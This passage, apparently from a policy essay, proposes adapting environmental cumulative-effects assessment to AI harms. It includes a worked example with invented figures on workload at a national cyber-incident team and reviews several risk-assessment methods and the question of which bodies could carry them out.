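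The evidence that AI's effects aggregate is moderately strong. Randomised experiments support the finding about similar stories, and the hiring study covers millions of real decisions. The evidence that this aggregation causes serious harm is weaker, because the story experiments did not measure losses and the hiring study could not measure merit. It is weaker still for loneliness. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the reasonable concern that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. However, an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation across 100 million people would mean that many people were slightly less satisfied, which doesn't show that families or communities would start to break down.

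Researchers have hardly studied whether different AI harms interact, so there is almost no direct evidence that such interactions are either common or rare. People who claim that AI harms multiply still rely on the mechanisms that Bales and others describe, or on analogies with pandemics and financial crises.

None of these studies provides evidence that harms such as missing an AI companion, a dull collection of stories or bad luck in a job application could lead to the collapse of a society. Researchers would need to show that such effects reduce response capacity, for instance by leaving hospitals short of staff or making people less willing to follow advice in an epidemic. The surges of requests that Schmitz and colleagues documented come closer because they affect institutions directly, but nobody has yet established whether the agencies became worse at handling anything else.

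## How a cumulative assessment of AI could be done

Researchers know little about whether AI harms interact, partly because no one is responsible for collecting the evidence. Environmental agencies have a procedure for collecting this kind of evidence, with six main parts: a valued component, a boundary, a baseline, a list of foreseeable actions, an acceptable condition, and an authority that can act on the result. All six have an equivalent for AI, but some transfer much better than others.

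### What to assess, and where

The valued component can be an institution instead of a fish stock. Courts, hospitals and emergency teams know roughly how much work they can handle, and many already record how much they receive. A right can also be a valued component. *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) discusses how city projects that track or nudge people can compromise freedoms that depend on public space, such as freedom of assembly. Few smart cities are built from scratch, so an official who reviews one new project at a time could overlook the existing ones.

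Components are harder to choose for general-purpose models. A mine affects fairly few things downstream, whereas one language model might affect courts, schools, banks and friendships. No developer could study them all before each release. It would be more practical for a government to choose perhaps a dozen components, keep a running assessment of each, and ask every large developer the same questions about them. This would still miss harm to anything the government left out.

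The boundary should be based on the component being assessed, not on the companies that affect it. For a national cyber-incident team, the boundary is the country it serves, even if an attacker in a second country uses a model from a third. AI's global reach puts many causes of the team's load beyond the government's control, but assessors can still count that load.

Tracing the load back to a company is harder. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that companies adapt and reuse one another's models and there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. If an attacker uses a product that one company built on another's model, both companies may report the same intrusion, and an assessor could count it twice.

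### The present load and the next release

AI changes so fast that a baseline from last year may be badly out of date, whereas most rivers change slowly and may have records going back decades. An assessor of AI would have to update the baseline several times a year and keep the old figures so that a gradual decline stayed visible.

An assessor can see that an institution is close to its limit without knowing how much of its load comes from AI. If a team can take only ten more cases a week, that is true whatever caused its existing cases. The causes matter when someone has to decide what to reduce, and a rough estimate may be enough for that.

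Future releases are harder to foresee than future mines. A mining company has to apply for a permit, so officials know about the mine well before it opens. AI developers often hide their plans from competitors, and even a developer that disclosed everything couldn't say how millions of people would use its model. Assessors can instead base forecasts on what happened after earlier releases. If a team's workload rose by between 2 and 8 per cent in the three months after each of the last five major models, a similar rise is a sensible forecast for the next. This method is least reliable for a model with a new kind of ability, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

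### Limits, benefits and authority

Many public institutions have a service standard, such as a deadline for answering requests, that can serve as the acceptable condition. This may make the condition easier to set for AI than in ecology, where perhaps nobody knows how much sediment the salmon can survive. Public trust and people's ability to concentrate have no such standard, so any limit for them would be largely arbitrary.

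Benefits complicate the comparison with a limit. A mine rarely benefits the trout it affects, but the same AI model can help attackers break into a network and help defenders repair it. The assessor should subtract the help from the harm where both affect the same component. Benefits and harms to different components are much harder to compare, such as faster drug discovery and a slower incident team. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Applied to AI, this could justify harming one group to help another, so the assessor should also report who gains and who loses. Children are one group to consider separately. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* cites a European Commission panel's view that children are particularly sensitive to some features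 of these systems because their attention and self-control are still developing.

The regulator's authority is the part that transfers least well to AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act make developers assess or report certain risks, but none of them requires a permit for each new model, as a ministry would for a mine. Kommerskollegium's *Collective societal risks*, a report from Sweden's trade agency, argues that EU market rules do not easily cover the collective effects of AI products that influence people's behaviour, because each product is lawful. A regulator that can act only against unlawful products could not act against any of them.

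### A worked example: the incident team

All the numbers in this example are invented. A national cyber-incident team has 60 analysts who each work five days a week, so its capacity is 300 analyst-days a week. The valued component is its ability to deal with serious incidents promptly. The assessor converts every load into analyst-days so that different kinds can be added:

| Weekly load on the team (invented) | Analyst-days |
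|---|---|
| Incidents that don't involve AI | 150 |
| Fraud messages written with chatbots from developers A and B | 30 |
| Intrusions by attackers using A's coding agent | 25 |
| Flaws in software that businesses wrote with AI | 15 |
| Business AI agents that leak data or run the wrong commands | 12 |
| False or duplicate reports that people generate with AI | 18 |
| Work saved by AI tools for defenders | −20 |
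| Total | 230 |

Waiting times grow faster than the load. In a simple model of a queue, a team that uses a share *u* of its capacity has an average wait proportional to *u* ÷ (1 − *u*). Suppose serious incidents wait 24 hours on average when the team uses 85 per cent of its capacity, and the government sets this as the longest acceptable average wait. The load can then be at most 255 analyst-days a week. At the present load of 230, the average wait is about 14 hours.

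Developer C now wants to release a model. Attackers would use it to create 18 analyst-days of extra work a week and defenders would use it to save 6, so the net increase would be 12. Developer D's model, planned for release in the same month, would add 20.

| Models released | Weekly load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 230 | 14 hours |
| C only | 242 | 18 hours |
| D only | 250 | 21 hours |
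| Both | 262 | 29 hours |

In its pathway review, C tests whether the model could enable a severe cyberattack that would otherwise be out of reach. It finds that the model couldn't, and that it mainly makes routine intrusions quicker. The model also passes the reviews for weapons and loss of control, so C concludes that it can go ahead with ordinary safeguards. If C also checked how much this model alone would add to the incident team's workload, it would find an increase of about 5 per cent, which leaves the team within its limit.

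In the cumulative review, either model is still acceptable alone, but the two together would exceed the limit unless someone first removes at least 7 analyst-days of work or the team expands. The review doesn't show which developer should give way, and perhaps neither has to. A better reporting form that halved the false and duplicate reports would save 9 analyst-days and bring the wait down to about 23 hours. Hiring two more analysts would have roughly the same effect.

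These conclusions are only as reliable as the forecasts. If attackers using C's model could add between half and twice the estimated work, the wait with both models could be between 23 and 59 hours. A forecast this uncertain is enough to justify a better form, but probably not enough to block a useful product.

The cumulative result also matters for severe attacks. Suppose a major attack would take 50 analyst-days in one week, on top of the team's usual work. The team could handle it now, and could barely handle it after either release alone. After both releases, the team would need 312 analyst-days that week but have only 300. A pathway reviewer who assumed a full response would therefore underestimate the damage, even if every test of the model was accurate.

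### Proposed methods

The network of sector monitors that Kasirzadeh recommends would work somewhat like financial supervision. The monitors would share data to detect when combined disruptions were approaching a critical threshold. The separate central control of the most advanced AI would resemble the controls on the spread of nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh suggests only that whoever sets the thresholds should use risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and keep the thresholds up to date. Without a number like the incident team's 255, the monitors could collect a lot of data and still not know when to raise the alarm.

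*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more detailed method, adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors work through a system's abilities, specialist knowledge and connections to the outside world, and construct scenarios in which these lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps and rate its severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. The ratings are broad bands, because an exact probability for something unprecedented would be false precision. In the more thorough versions, assessors also check whether two features of a system make each other more dangerous, and how harm could spread, for example through "accrual", in which small harms add up, or "correlation", as when many hospitals adopt similar models that all disadvantage the same group of patients.

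The headline result leaves out much of this detail. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that averaging can't hide a serious danger. This is sensible, but it doesn't add the risks together, so ten dangerous scenarios can produce the same headline as one. A careful reader could see the difference in an accompanying grid, which counts the scenarios at each level. The method is also designed for one system at a time, so C could use it to learn a great deal about its own model but very little about D's. Wisakanto and colleagues call for research on failures that several AI systems share.

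Chin's pathway models have a similar limitation. They map six catastrophic risks separately and assign no probabilities, though Chin acknowledges that real risks are interconnected. A cumulative assessor could still use the maps to look for links between the risks. For instance, the pathways for biological weapons and cyberattacks both include measures to limit the damage after an attack, so the assessor could ask whether both responses would need the same officials. Chin's map of gradual loss of control also shows where to intervene. The hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want, so there is little to restrict at the source. Most interventions have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people it displaces.

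Šucha (2026), in *The silent accumulation*, applies environmental methods to people's minds instead of institutions. A regulator may consider a recommendation feed, a predictive keyboard and an AI assistant to be low-risk, but the same person may use all three every day. Šucha would measure this exposure in five ways:

- frequency, or how often someone uses AI systems
- duration, both of each session and over a lifetime
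- intensity, or how actively the systems shape what the person thinks and does
- diversity, or how many kinds of system the person uses
- timing, since children may be more vulnerable

AI's effects might add up, amplify one another, or appear only above some threshold. Šucha suggests that developers' audits should consider the other AI systems people already use. Governments could add tests of attention, emotional control and independent decision-making to existing surveys, such as the PISA school assessments. For the first three years, pilot studies would check whether exposure to AI predicts differences between people. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would weaken if exposure doesn't predict them.

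The plan is easier to test than most in this field, but the five measures have no common unit. An hour with a flirtatious companion is more intense than an hour with an AI maths tutor, but nobody knows how much more it should count. The pilots would also compare people who already use AI to different degrees, so they would have the same difficulty separating cause from effect as existing surveys of chatbot users. Šucha also acknowledges that the analogy with pollution is limited, because people absorb chemicals passively but make conscious choices about technology.

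### Can the risks become one number?

Ziosi and colleagues list the aggregation of AI risks as an open problem and deliberately propose no solutions. Other industries sometimes use a weighted sum, which can give the most important hazards more weight, or methods that allow for dependence between risks. There is little research on whether these work for advanced AI. Its risks include deaths, economic damage, loss of trust and violations of rights. These may seem impossible to compare, and some can be measured much better than others. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often omit the criteria for accepting the total risk or leave them implicit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

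Starting from valued components avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to add the incident team's limit, which is in analyst-days, to a hospital's, which might be in beds. A government could keep both kinds of test. A model that failed a pathway threshold could not make up for it with good results elsewhere, and a model that passed every pathway threshold might still have to wait if an institution was close to its limit. This would not produce a single figure for a model's total risk, but the people deciding about C and D wouldn't need one.

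### Who could do it?

Four kinds of organisation could carry out the assessment, and none has everything it needs:

| | What it knows | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own tests, users and plans | Its own models | Can't see rivals' plans |
| Sector regulator | The load on institutions in its sector | Local rules and sometimes capacity | Knows little about future models |
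| National institute | Whatever developers and regulators share with it | Usually only its advice | Needs others to act |
| International body | Trends across countries | Common methods | Governments can ignore it |

Environmental practice suggests that developers should not assess cumulative effects alone. IENE's *Cumulative effects*, from a European network on transport infrastructure and nature, says these assessments typically exceed a single developer's technical or financial responsibility. The impact-assessment association IAIA wants cumulative effects to be central to strategic studies, which cover whole plans or programmes. The AI equivalent would be a regular assessment of each valued component. Developers could consult it before a release instead of starting from scratch.

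A national institute is probably the best choice to add up the loads, using data from regulators and the institutions themselves. Public databases of AI incidents would be a poor substitute because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, reports to them are mostly voluntary and favour cases that attract attention. They also warn that a growing volume of incident reports could overload regulators, so a badly designed monitoring system might add to the loads.

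Developers could give the institute their forecasts in confidence, but publishing the total could reveal them. If the institute announced an expected load of 262, C could subtract the present load and its own 12 analyst-days to get D's figure. It would be safer to announce only that planned releases would exceed the limit.

An international body would be most useful for making national figures comparable. ICES, an intergovernmental organisation for marine science, has a working group developing a common framework for cumulative assessments of the sea. Without any power over developers, a similar group for AI could agree on what counts as an AI-related incident, so that all countries counted the same things.

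### Cost, distraction and the power to act

The effort required is a serious objection to the more ambitious proposals. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method takes substantial expertise and resources, which could rule it out for urgent decisions or small organisations. *Developing a conceptual framework*, a study of hydropower planning in Brazil, calls cumulative assessment one of the most challenging and complex kinds of impact assessment. Even experienced pollution regulators have been slow to adopt it. According to UCS's *Ask a Scientist*, the US Environmental Protection Agency released a document on bringing cumulative impacts into its science and policymaking only in late 2024.

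The incident-team assessment would cost much less than monitoring the attention and emotions of a whole population, because it mostly needs staffing and workload figures that a well-run team already has. A few people could update it every quarter. The evidence of harm is also weaker for whole populations, so it makes sense to start with institutions.

Cumulative assessment could also distract people from the worst risks. It mostly needs people who understand workloads and staffing, not specialists in biological weapons, but it would still take up executives' and regulators' limited time. A developer should not postpone its tests for weapons risks to estimate its effect on a dozen public services, so pathway tests should come first. The list of components should start with institutions that would have to respond to a severe attack, so that the extra work also improves estimates of the worst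 risks.

The hardest objection is that nobody may be able to act on the result. British Columbia's auditors had this worry when they found that officials had no obligation to use the province's new assessments. The problem is smaller when the remedy is a better form or two more analysts, because the ministry that funds the team can provide either without power over AI companies. If the only remedy is to restrict a model, someone needs legal authority over its developer. That authority may not help even then if the developer is abroad or has already published the model's weights.

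A government could make it more likely that an assessment leads to action by agreeing on its responses in advance. In the example, it might ask developers for forecasts when the average wait reached 18 hours and pay for more analysts at 21 hours. At 24 hours, a regulator could require stronger safeguards or make developers stagger their releases. These steps would be easier to agree on before anyone knew which company they would hurt. If no ministry or regulator will commit to any such step, the government would do better to spend the money on analysts than on the assessment.
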